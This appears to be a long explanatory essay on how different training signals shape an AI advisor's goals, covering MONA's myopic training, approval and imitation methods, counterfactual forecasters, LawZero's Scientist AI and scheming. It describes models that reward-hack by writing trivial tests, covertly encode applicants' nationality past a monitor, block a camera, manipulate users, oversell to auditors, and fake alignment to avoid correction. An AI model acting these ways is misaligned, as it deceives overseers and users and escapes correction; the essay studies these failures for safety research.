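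The hard problem arises when a person's judgement determines what counts as good. An AI that plans to maximise her total approval has a reason to deceive or pressure her, since she will approve afterwards. An approval-directed agent avoids this by using her present judgement to evaluate plans. Suppose the café advisor is considering exploiting the user's fears. Once he is happily running a franchise, he will rate that advice 9, but if he saw the plan today he would rate it 2. He would rate a candid warning 6 at either time. An advisor that maximises his future approval will manipulate him, because he will rate the manipulation 9 and the warning only 6. An advisor that applies his present standards will warn him, because he now rates the manipulation only 2.

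Demski listed two open problems with this approach. One is how far to trust the learned model that has to stand in for the human judge, since no person could inspect every plan an AI considers. The other is how a system that seeks approval for individual actions can compete with systems that plan ahead.

In 2026 Byrnes proposed that people already work somewhat like this when they take pride in their own honesty. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and he might be sure he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But considering the trick makes Alex ashamed, because he imagines what Hugh would think of it now. Alex judges the plan by this imagined reaction before he acts, so the approval he would later get from the real Hugh doesn't count in its favour. Byrnes attributes the pride to what he calls *approval reward*, a hypothetical part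 of the brain's innate reward system.

If Byrnes is right, a generally intelligent mind can evaluate plans by someone's present standards, so the idea is more than theoretical. But people sometimes deceive those they admire, and an imagined judge can come to differ from the real one with nothing to correct it. Byrnes offered the analogy as something to study and said he did not know whether it leads to a safe design.

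Training on a person's ratings doesn't automatically produce an advisor of this kind either. The rater reads what the model wrote before scoring it, so persuasive wording can raise the score. Developers can more directly control whether training rewards the model for setting up high ratings later.

### Cutting off later credit

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, makes this idea into a training algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whatever makes $r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$ large, where $r_i$ is the score at step $i$, so an action can be worth taking purely for what it makes possible. Farquhar and colleagues replace every term after the first with an overseer's judgement. They look for a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action $a$ in each situation $s_i$, that satisfies

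$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward for the step. The second, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, made without seeing what the step leads to. The model can therefore still learn to pursue long-term goals, but only in ways that made sense to her beforehand.

Developers need to change little in an ordinary training run. They let the model act as usual and record what it does. Then they split each recording into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as if it were a complete task.

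Suppose a model has two ways to do a two-step task. It can take the honest route and do decent work at both steps, or it can use the first step to set up an easy win at the second.

| Route | First score | Second score | Ordinary training compares | Short-sighted training compares at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Set-up | 5 | 11 | 16 | 5 |

Ordinary training counts the reward from both steps, 12 for honest work and 16 for the set-up, so the AI learns the set-up. Short-sighted training counts only the first step, where honest work earns 6 and the set-up earns 5, so the AI does not learn it. The overseer only has to rate the set-up's first step slightly below honest work; she doesn't have to recognise it as part of a scheme. Discounting later rewards would not reliably help, because the set-up still earns more at any discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.2,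 where $5 + 11\gamma > 6 + 6\gamma$.

With short-sighted training, the model would also learn the set-up step if the overseer gave it a 7. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a trick, but training can still reward the model for using one that is already available. If the model ever reached the second step by way of the set-up, for example, it would still be rewarded for taking the 11.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using causal diagrams. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its reward through that thing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the paths from action to reward run through every later situation and every later reward. Under MONA, they stop at the current step but still run through the current approval, so the model still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of what it is doing now.

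### Code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments. They designed these environments to make multi-step reward hacking easy to observe.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems. For each problem, it wrote ten test cases and then code that had to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code's score depended mostly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with separate tests that the model never saw.

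After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the hidden tests, and this held across ten runs of each method. Both models had tried the trick during training. An easy test could score as well as a rigorous one at the first step, so the overseer gave the MONA model no particular incentive to write good tests, but also no incentive to make them worse.

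Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this instruction subtly affected what it explored and learned, which complicates the result.

In the second environment, the model summarised each loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at it. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

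The ordinary model scored well above that with almost no penalty from the monitor. It had learned to word its summaries differently depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, which confirmed that nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance. The researchers ran each method five times.

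An accident in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary model to hide what it was doing. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality indirectly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned.

The third environment was a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The researchers wanted it to push in one box, after which the camera would detect the box and end the game. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both. Ten extra moves lose only 0.1 points, so blocking the camera earned a higher score, and agents trained over a long horizon learned to do it. With MONA,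 the agent pushed in only one box. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

They also varied the quality of the overseer's judgement in this environment. They began with ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly, and added random noise. The noisier the approval, the longer the training horizon had to be for the agent to do the task well. A longer horizon also made the agent more likely to find the trick, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating.

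These experiments are good evidence that how training assigns credit across steps can cause reward hacking by itself, since both methods received the same scores in the main comparisons. They also show that scoring individual steps is not enough to prevent it, because the ordinarily trained models also got feedback on their tests and summaries, but credit from the second step outweighed it. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often the problem arises, since the language models took only two steps, in environments designed to encourage reward hacking. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in auctions, the researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried colluding but didn't settle on it, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA.

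### A comparison with ordinary ratings

MONA resembles ordinary training on ratings because both reward a model for a judgement that someone makes before the consequences arrive. If a user asks one question, gets one reply and rates it, there are no later rewards to credit to that reply, so short-sighted optimisation changes nothing. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy in such exchanges, because a flattering reply is a reward hack that takes only one step.

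A user with a thumbs-up button reports whether he likes the reply, while a MONA overseer estimates how much it will help in the long run. She can spend days on that estimate, ask the model to explain its reply, or commission research. The explanation may help her, but it also gives the model another chance to persuade her.

In longer conversations, it also matters whether a message gets credit for what later messages achieve, as it did with the frightening question about the user's children. If the developer scores each message separately and passes no credit back from later ones, a message that prepares the user for a later recommendation is rewarded only if it looks good in its own right. But the developer has to decide what counts as a step. If she treats the whole conversation as one step, the advisor can frighten the user and then sell him a franchise within that step, and MONA does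 nothing to prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can still judge accurately. For an advisor, that might be a message or a short exchange.

They also disagree with Liang and colleagues' proposal to rate advice in hindsight. They accept that it addresses sycophancy, but argue that it makes multi-step hacking possible again. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep judging advice before anyone acts on it and find other ways to help the overseer see through flattery. The approval must not depend on what actually happened, and even simulated outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking.

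### Hidden thinking and persuaded auditors

Byrnes agreed with Karnofsky that cutting off credit from real actions would stop training from contributing to the gradual slide, but he doubted that this would achieve much.

His first complaint was about the word "process". An overseer sees the AI's proposals but not the thinking that produced them, even if she feels that she is watching it work. The AI could be planning something quite different, and a series of reasonable proposals would not reveal it. Karnofsky answered that he had never promised that the AI would not do dangerous planning. He was relying on developers not having rewarded such planning, even if the AI had room to do it. His answer clears up the disagreement but does not remove the risk, so an overseer who wants to know what the AI is thinking needs some other tool.

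Byrnes also pointed out that this kind of training rewards proposals for looking better than they are. He expected explanations to become more elaborate over time, then gradually become manipulative or false wherever auditors could not check them. Karnofsky thought a tendency to oversell proposals was not the sort that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes was inclined to agree. That may be reassuring for an AI that designs car parts, but it is less so for an advisor, because overselling is one of the main ways advice goes wrong. An advisor that learns to persuade an expert overseer may persuade its users even more easily.

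The largest remaining disagreement between the two was over the objection about goal misgeneralisation. An AI can better predict what an auditor will approve of if it predicts what its proposals would lead to, because the auditor is trying to predict the same thing. Its expectations about the future therefore correlate with reward, and Byrnes thought it would probably come to have preferences about the future too. He granted that training would remove any preference that led the AI to give up approval now for something later, but argued that in training the preference would usually help to win approval, so nothing would remove it. The preference might conflict with winning approval only in a new situation, perhaps one where a capable AI could escape correction, and by then further training would come too late.

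Karnofsky accepted that this could happen but thought it noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes. Byrnes replied that this shows only that training on outcomes is worse, not that training on approval is safe. Karnofsky's comparison matters to a developer who has to choose one of the two signals, but a developer deciding whether to build the system at all needs to know whether training on approval is safe.

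In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that a model could stumble on a multi-step hack in which every step happens to look good, though they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks. They add that a model with a character of its own might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

### What the safety costs

Byrnes's strongest objection concerned the *alignment tax*, the capability a developer gives up by using a safer method. He thought the tax might be zero or negative for the AI systems of the time, but he expected it to be very large for much more capable systems, possibly so large that the AI could do nothing important.

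He asks readers to imagine doing a job under this regime. An ordinary employee may not care about the project, but she knows she will see her boss next week and people will answer her emails. Under short-sighted training, the AI behaves as if the world will end when it presses "send" and its boss will then judge that one email. It has no stake in whether anyone reads the email, except so far as the boss considered that beforehand.

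This causes trouble when the worker knows more about the project than the boss. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who has not followed the design cannot distinguish it from many other plausible emails. If she gives them all the same score, training will not favour the useful one. To do better, she might have to repeat much of the project herself.

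Requests for information are especially hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing a laser sensor claims to be unsure about a safety rule and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor doesn't know whether the AI is really unsure. Training therefore rewards the AI for questions that seem likely to resolve its uncertainty, whether or not they would. The café advisor has a milder form of this problem. An overseer can easily see why it should ask about the rent, but she may miss the point of a question that depends on something the user mentioned twenty messages earlier.

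Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback. They give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would probably never have produced it, since no overseer would have approved. They expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition, because it does not optimise the total. But the coding experiment shows that less measured reward can mean better work when the measure is flawed, and life advice has nothing close to the perfect measure of success that Go has.

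They also argue that a model trained with MONA can outperform its overseer. If she can correctly estimate, for every possible step, how well she would do if she took over from there, MONA produces a model that does at least as well as she would, because it always takes the step she rates highest. If she had perfect foresight, MONA would find the best possible policy. These theorems establish that the method can go beyond copying an expert, but they assume ideal training and accurate estimates, and Byrnes's aeroplane example is about overseers whose estimates are poor.

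Limiting an AI to proposals that a careful expert can understand may reduce performance less in advice than in aeroplane design. An advisor loses only the recommendations that would have worked without making sense to the expert. Much of that advice would not have persuaded users anyway, since they have good reason to distrust a recommendation that nobody can explain to them. The loss grows with the gap in ability between the advisor and the expert. It could be small for advice about a lease and large for advice about a rare disease, where the advisor may notice patterns that no doctor recognises.

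In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the AI systems of the time. They thought developers could still catch and fix most reward hacking, and that the stakes were limited. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors to detect them all. Byrnes cautioned that his estimate of the tax might not apply to language models, because it assumed future AI would learn more like a human brain, by planning and trial and error.

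## The case for imitation and prediction in place of reward

Even a careful overseer rewards a model for what she thinks of its replies, so training can teach the model to persuade her. Some researchers propose not scoring replies at all, and instead training a model either to imitate a good human advisor or to predict what is likely to happen and leave the decision to the user.

### Copying a good adviser

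Imitation training starts from records of advice. For each question $x$, the developer has the reply $y$ that a human adviser gave. The model assigns that reply a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and training adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives the adviser's warning about the café a probability of 20%, the loss is about 1.6, and at 60% it is about 0.5. The loss doesn't depend on how the user reacted or on any reply the model wrote itself. Because nobody reacts to the model's replies during imitation training, a frightening question can't become more common because it worked on a user, as it can in reinforcement learning.

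But the human advisers may have chosen their words for their effect on the listener. Advisers sometimes flatter their clients or give advice mainly to sell something. In the café example, human advisers encouraged the user three times in ten and steered him into the franchise once in ten, and a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same.

A developer can choose which advisers to copy, but how she chooses affects what the model learns. If she keeps only the conversations that users rated 7 or higher, she loses the candid warnings, which users gave a 6, and the copy learns to encourage 75% of the time and steer the other 25%. The training formula hasn't changed, but she is now selecting data for immediate approval. If she then has the model write new replies and trains it on the popular ones, this is very close to reinforcement learning. Choosing examples by a careful overseer's judgement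 would keep the warnings, and Ought proposed roughly this for its business advisor.

A model might also learn the goals behind the behaviour it copies. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think a model trained on human text plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation, though they did not test this. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, mentions a similar possibility as a potential advantage. If advanced AI needs to be able to pursue goals, a model might acquire that ability by imitating a person who has it. An advisor that copies someone who plans for her clients' profits may therefore plan for profits too. Imitation at least doesn't search for more effective ways to pursue profits than the human used.

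### Copying an adviser who has help

An advisor trained on ordinary lease advice will mostly give ordinary lease advice. Hubinger allows that a model could become stronger than the people it imitates, for example by finding a more compact way to do what they do. *Imitative amplification* is meant to improve the advice before the model copies it. A human answers questions with the current model's help, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. The process then repeats with the improved model.

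Suppose an adviser splits the lease question into three: whether the rent is normal for the street, how many coffees a day would cover it, and what leaving early would cost. In the first round, the model learns to answer as one adviser would alone. In the second, the adviser puts her three questions to that model, so her answer draws on the equivalent of four people's work. If every question splits into three and the model copies each round's answers perfectly, the third round draws on 13 people's work and the fourth on 40. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process approaches an enormous tree of people who consult each other to answer a question, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

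Whether such a tree gives good advice depends on the people in it. Hubinger hopes developers can make it safe by controlling what those people do, but he accepts that the people might follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. The tree also fails at problems that need a flash of insight and that nobody can break into easier parts. He expected imitation to compete well at general-purpose decision-making and less well at skills such as fine motor control, which is encouraging for training advisors.

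Amplification creates a new incentive problem, because the model's answers influence the human whose final answer it has to predict. A model that took this into account might give simpler, less useful answers to make her easier to predict. Hubinger would therefore check that the model is *myopic*, meaning it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the output's consequences. The human would inspect the model with the help of an earlier version, though a deceptive model might still evade the inspection.

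*Approval-based amplification* keeps the human and her AI helpers, but she scores the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. Christiano and Ought moved from imitation to this version. According to a participant's summary of their discussions, Christiano saw a big problem with imitation once the human and her helpers become more capable than the model can be. Suppose she calculates that the café must sell 214 coffees a day, and the model can't do that calculation. The model might learn to reproduce her sentence with the wrong number, which would match almost every word but could ruin the user. If she were scoring answers, she could give that one a low score and reward a simpler one within the model's ability, such as advice to negotiate a break clause.

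One reply to Christiano was that the person being imitated could simplify her answers, as a teacher does for a child, and simplify them further whenever the model stopped learning. William Saunders, who took part in the same discussions, also thought that experiments with people would be easier to run with approval, but he still leaned towards imitation where it was feasible. Approval brings back the incentive to impress the scorer, even if a method like MONA limits how far back credit for later results extends.

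### Whether a copy can go on learning

A human adviser who works with a client for ten years keeps learning. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that imitation cannot reproduce this kind of learning. After training, the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, no longer change. The model then has to use only its temporary calculations and the text it is given to imitate a person whose brain keeps changing.

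Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it several linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Each time the model produces a word, it has to make sense of the text again in a limited number of steps, and it cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would need to understand the subject to understand its notes. A human student would spend weeks on the same books, and her brain would change as she read.

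A critic commenting on the post answered that a model can write down the results of one long calculation and use them to start the next. A good explanation of matrices that the model wrote for itself, for example, might let it move on to eigenvectors. He thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such notes, though inefficiently. Using reinforcement learning this way might rescue language models, but it gives up on pure imitation. Another commenter pointed to methods that quickly convert documents into changes to the model's weights. Byrnes replied that these methods were not what he calls real continual learning. More generally, he argued that if software retrains a model in a loop, the learning comes from the loop and not from imitation.

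The linear algebra experiment would test Byrnes's prediction, but he said nobody had run it. Even if he is right, much everyday advice would be unaffected, because leases and cash flow are familiar concepts and the details of one café fit easily in a conversation. His objection matters more for an advisor meant to master a new field alongside its user.

### Scoring a forecast against events

A forecaster can learn from results without copying anyone, and without anyone rewarding it for good results. Suppose it gives an event the probability $q$. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is $(q - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, the expected error is

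$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The forecaster minimises the first term by reporting $q = p$. It can reduce the second term only if its forecast influences the event.

Scoring an advisor's forecasts differs from rewarding it for the outcome. Suppose a café fails. A forecaster that gave it a 20% chance of survival has a squared error of 0.04, and one that gave it 80% has a squared error of 0.64. A forecaster can therefore score well even when many cafés fail, if it predicts the failures correctly. An advisor trained on the user's profits gets the same bad score whatever it believed about the café's chances, and can improve only by changing what happens to its users.

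The easiest way to keep the forecaster from affecting $p$ is to ask about events that have already happened but that the model hasn't learned about. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They used one language model to turn about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 into questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. Another model discarded bad questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer, since over 40% of the selected questions contained it. About 52,000 questions remained for training.

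The forecaster could read news articles published up to a month before each question's resolution date. It named its best guess and gave a probability $q$ that the guess was correct. Part of its reward was $1 - (1 - q)^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If the guess has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected value of this part is $2pq - q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The forecaster is therefore rewarded both for finding the most likely answer and for reporting its confidence honestly.

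But when the model's best guess on a hard question has a 5% chance of being correct, its highest expected score is 0.0025, barely more than the zero it gets for expressing no confidence. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. Rewarding only correct answers made the model's probabilities less reliable, so they combined the two rewards.

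*OpenForecaster*, the team's summary of the work, reports that the trained model was competitive with models of over 100 billion parameters in both accuracy and Brier score on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. Its calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities matched how often things happen, also improved, and the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. However, *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) notes that rewards computed from outcomes should in principle produce calibrated forecasters but in practice degrade calibration.

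News forecasts are also easier to score than forecasts of the results of advice. The café owner needs to know what will happen if he signs the lease and what will happen if he doesn't, but he will find out only one of these. Records of other cafés help, but the people who opened them may have had more money or experience than he does. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that observation cannot establish what causes what without either causal assumptions or the ability to act and see what happens. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated on news questions and still be wrong about how signing the lease would turn out for the café owner.

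### When a forecast changes the event

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts once people read it. Suppose a bank will lend to the café only if the forecaster gives it at least a 50% chance of surviving the year. The café has a 70% chance of surviving with the loan and a 5% chance without it. Forecasts of 70% and 5% would then both be accurate, but only the first would get the café its loan.

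An accurate forecast has an expected squared error of $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the café's chance of success. That is 0.21 at 70% and about 0.05 at 5%, so near-certain failure is easier to predict than probable success. If a developer trains the forecaster on what happens after the bank reads its forecasts, the forecaster will score better when it predicts failure and so causes it.

The remedy is to score each forecast as if nobody had read it. For example, the developer could hide a randomly chosen 1% of forecasts and train only on those. Suppose the bank lends half the time when it has no forecast. The café then has a $0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 37.5\%$ chance of surviving, and the forecaster does best by reporting 37.5%. Predicting failure would not improve its score, because the bank never sees the forecasts used for training. Researchers call a system that answers this way a *counterfactual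 oracle*.

The protection is incomplete. If the forecaster's goal includes its score on later questions, it may still choose an answer that makes those questions easier. Other forecasts that people do read can also affect the event. Finally, a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it may be wrong in the real one. For example, if the bank sees the forecast of 37.5%, it refuses the loan, and the café's chance falls to 5%. A useful advisor would tell the user that his chances are 70% with the loan and 5% without it.

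### LawZero's disinterested predictor

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor that gives such conditional answers but has no goal of making any of them come true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The 2026 paper explains how to train it and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor *disinterested* because training gives it no incentive to choose answers for their effects.

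They want it to learn from human text without imitating the people who wrote it. Before training, a process called *contextualization* labels each piece of data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or as a record that someone said something. If a franchise brochure promises that owners recover their investment in two years, the data say only that the brochure made this promise. Whether owners really do is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. Suppose the predictor starts at 30%, and such a brochure would make the promise 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

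$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.39$$

The sales pitch is therefore only weak evidence. An imitator trained on the same brochure would learn to write sales pitches.

The predictor is trained to match the full set of probabilities that follows from a fixed dataset and a broad set of starting assumptions. It may forecast the consequences of its own answers, but no part of training, including the choice of which version to release, can reward or penalise it for those consequences. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement *consequence-invariance*. If the developers later observe what the predictor's answers led to, they can add those observations to the data for a new training run, but only as facts for the predictor to explain.

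To handle self-fulfilling forecasts, ordinary software around the predictor checks what would happen if it released each possible answer. In the café example, both 70% and 5% would come true if released. The software then has to choose between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. Sometimes no forecast would come true. For example, a forecast of 50% or more might attract a competitor and cut the café's chance to 30%, while a lower one would leave it at 60%. The software could then release the least wrong forecast, which in whole numbers is 49%.

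One of the paper's examples shows what consequence-invariance is meant to prevent. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast from 25% to 75% that it will move up is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore push the number towards 5 by predicting a rise whenever it was below 5 and a fall whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards 5 would come with an equal pull towards −5, and it could not steer the number to either. But it could still hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say that how well the protection works depends on how many such symmetries exist in the real world.

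### What the safety theorem proves

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In the finished system, a guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that seems likely to raise the risk of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk beyond a chosen limit. They prove that, at any stage of training,

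$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

We can sort all the predictors that training might start from into groups with similar training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

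The proof takes only a few lines if one assumes that $C$ exists. Showing that $C$ and $R$ are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that $C$ should be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm, and that $R$ should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, they imagine a predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

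That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A single false premise, such as that flattering vulnerable people is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors relied on it, the share would be 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors tend to occur together. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow ranges of training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

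Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that doesn't need $C$ or $R$. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the ideal probabilities, so it will be safe if a predictor with those probabilities would be safe behind the guardrail. But the safety of that ideal predictor is another assumption, since many answers that each seem acceptable could together cause serious harm. Poor data can also make the ideal probabilities wrong.

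LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes a design with requirements and reports no experiments. It specifies what contextualization should achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The paper presents its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as a guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

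Leaving out agents is a serious limitation, because a useful advisor has to ask questions and look things up. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that cannot actively seek information will fall behind those that can. Bengio and colleagues answer that the surrounding software can do the searching, as long as it searches only to improve the current prediction and nobody trains the predictor on the wider effects. But the same software could use the predictor to estimate how likely the user is to make money after each of a thousand possible replies, then send him the one with the best odds. If that reply worked by frightening him into buying the franchise, an honest predictor would have helped choose a manipulative reply.

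## The case that feedback does not settle what a model wants

Developers can reward a model for results, reward it for an overseer's approval, or train it to copy good advisors. In each case, they select the model by its behavior in training, and models with very different goals can behave the same way during training. Some researchers therefore doubt that any training signal determines what the finished advisor will pursue.

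### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explained this doubt in a guest post on Karnofsky's blog. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it and manage his life. He can't check references, so he has to invent a test. There are three types of applicant: *saints*, who want to look after his long-term interests; *sycophants*, who want to please him now or satisfy the letter of his instructions; and *schemers*, who want his money and power for their own purposes.

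The tests he might invent closely resemble the training signals in dispute. He can ask the applicants to explain their plans and pick whoever makes the most sense to him, as an overseer judges advice before anyone acts on it. He can show them how he would decide and hire the one who decides most like him, which is imitation. Or he can let each run the company for a while and keep the one whose results seemed best, which is outcome feedback. A sycophant could pass any of these tests, and so could a schemer who behaves well until the job is secure.

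The analogy assumes a grader far less capable than the applicants. An experienced accountant overseeing advice about leases would catch much that a child would miss. But even grading without mistakes can fail to determine which goal a model learns. Langosco and colleagues' agent was correctly rewarded for opening boxes, yet it learned to collect keys.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. In their example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining. An honest AI gives its own best guess about everything, while another AI gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true.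 The two give the same answers to the questions the developers can check, so even perfectly accurate feedback rewards them equally.

A café advisor could differ from its overseer in the same way. The overseer can check the rent, but she may not be able to check the advisor's estimate of whether the user would come to hate working weekends. An honest advisor would tell the user its estimate, while a dishonest one would tell him whatever the overseer would find convincing. The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely the dishonest advisor is. It also doesn't rule out methods that inspect a model's internal workings. Cotra reports that optimists expect a model rewarded for honesty on checkable questions to be honest on the others too, because they think "answer honestly" is the easiest rule for training to find.

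### Goals that outgrow the task

Ngo and colleagues argue that capable models will probably learn *broadly-scoped goals*, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations. As an example of this kind of generalisation, they cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English and which then followed them in French too. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler for a network to represent. An advisor rewarded for its clients' first-year profits could therefore learn the goal of making clients richer, with no time limit. Similarly, people who grow up wanting the approval of those around them may later seek it from millions of strangers.

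A broad goal can also survive training that rewards something else. If a model with such a goal looks only one step ahead, it acts on the goal, scores badly, and training changes it. If it plans years ahead and understands that it is in training, it has a reason to behave as the trainers want so that it can keep its goal and act on it later. Training would then remove the short-range version of the goal and leave the long-range version in place. This complicates Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb that models tend to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, since almost any long-range goal could come to correlate with reward in this way.

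Cotra describes how such a goal might arise in a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model develops a drive to understand those subjects. Later it works out that it is in training, and that its developers would remove the drive if they noticed it getting in the way. It then designs drugs exactly as they want until they can no longer correct it.

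*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of model that would both aim for high scores. It defines an *episode* as the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimise, which may differ from what the developers call an episode. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants the score for its own sake and cares about nothing after the episode. A *schemer* wants something beyond the episode and scores well to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

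By this definition, short-sighted optimisation shortens the episode to a single step. A model that wants only the reward on that step has no reason to set up a trick for later, but a schemer would still try to score well on every step. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which goals training favours, therefore concludes that process-based supervision does not select against schemers.

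The essay also describes an "honest test" that could distinguish the two. The developers credibly offer a model a high score for doing something plainly harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even though it knows the developers will then try to remove its reward-seeking. A model whose main goal is to be deployed has a reason to refuse.

Carlsmith's gut estimate was about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train a model on long real-world tasks, and the model is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. His main worry is that many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while far fewer would lead it to perform well without scheming. But planning a deception takes extra reasoning, which could lower a model's scores. Scheming also may not preserve the model's goal, because training keeps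 adjusting even a model that scores well. And until a model understands that it is being trained, training will select against a long-range goal that lowers its reward.

### Turner's argument about reward

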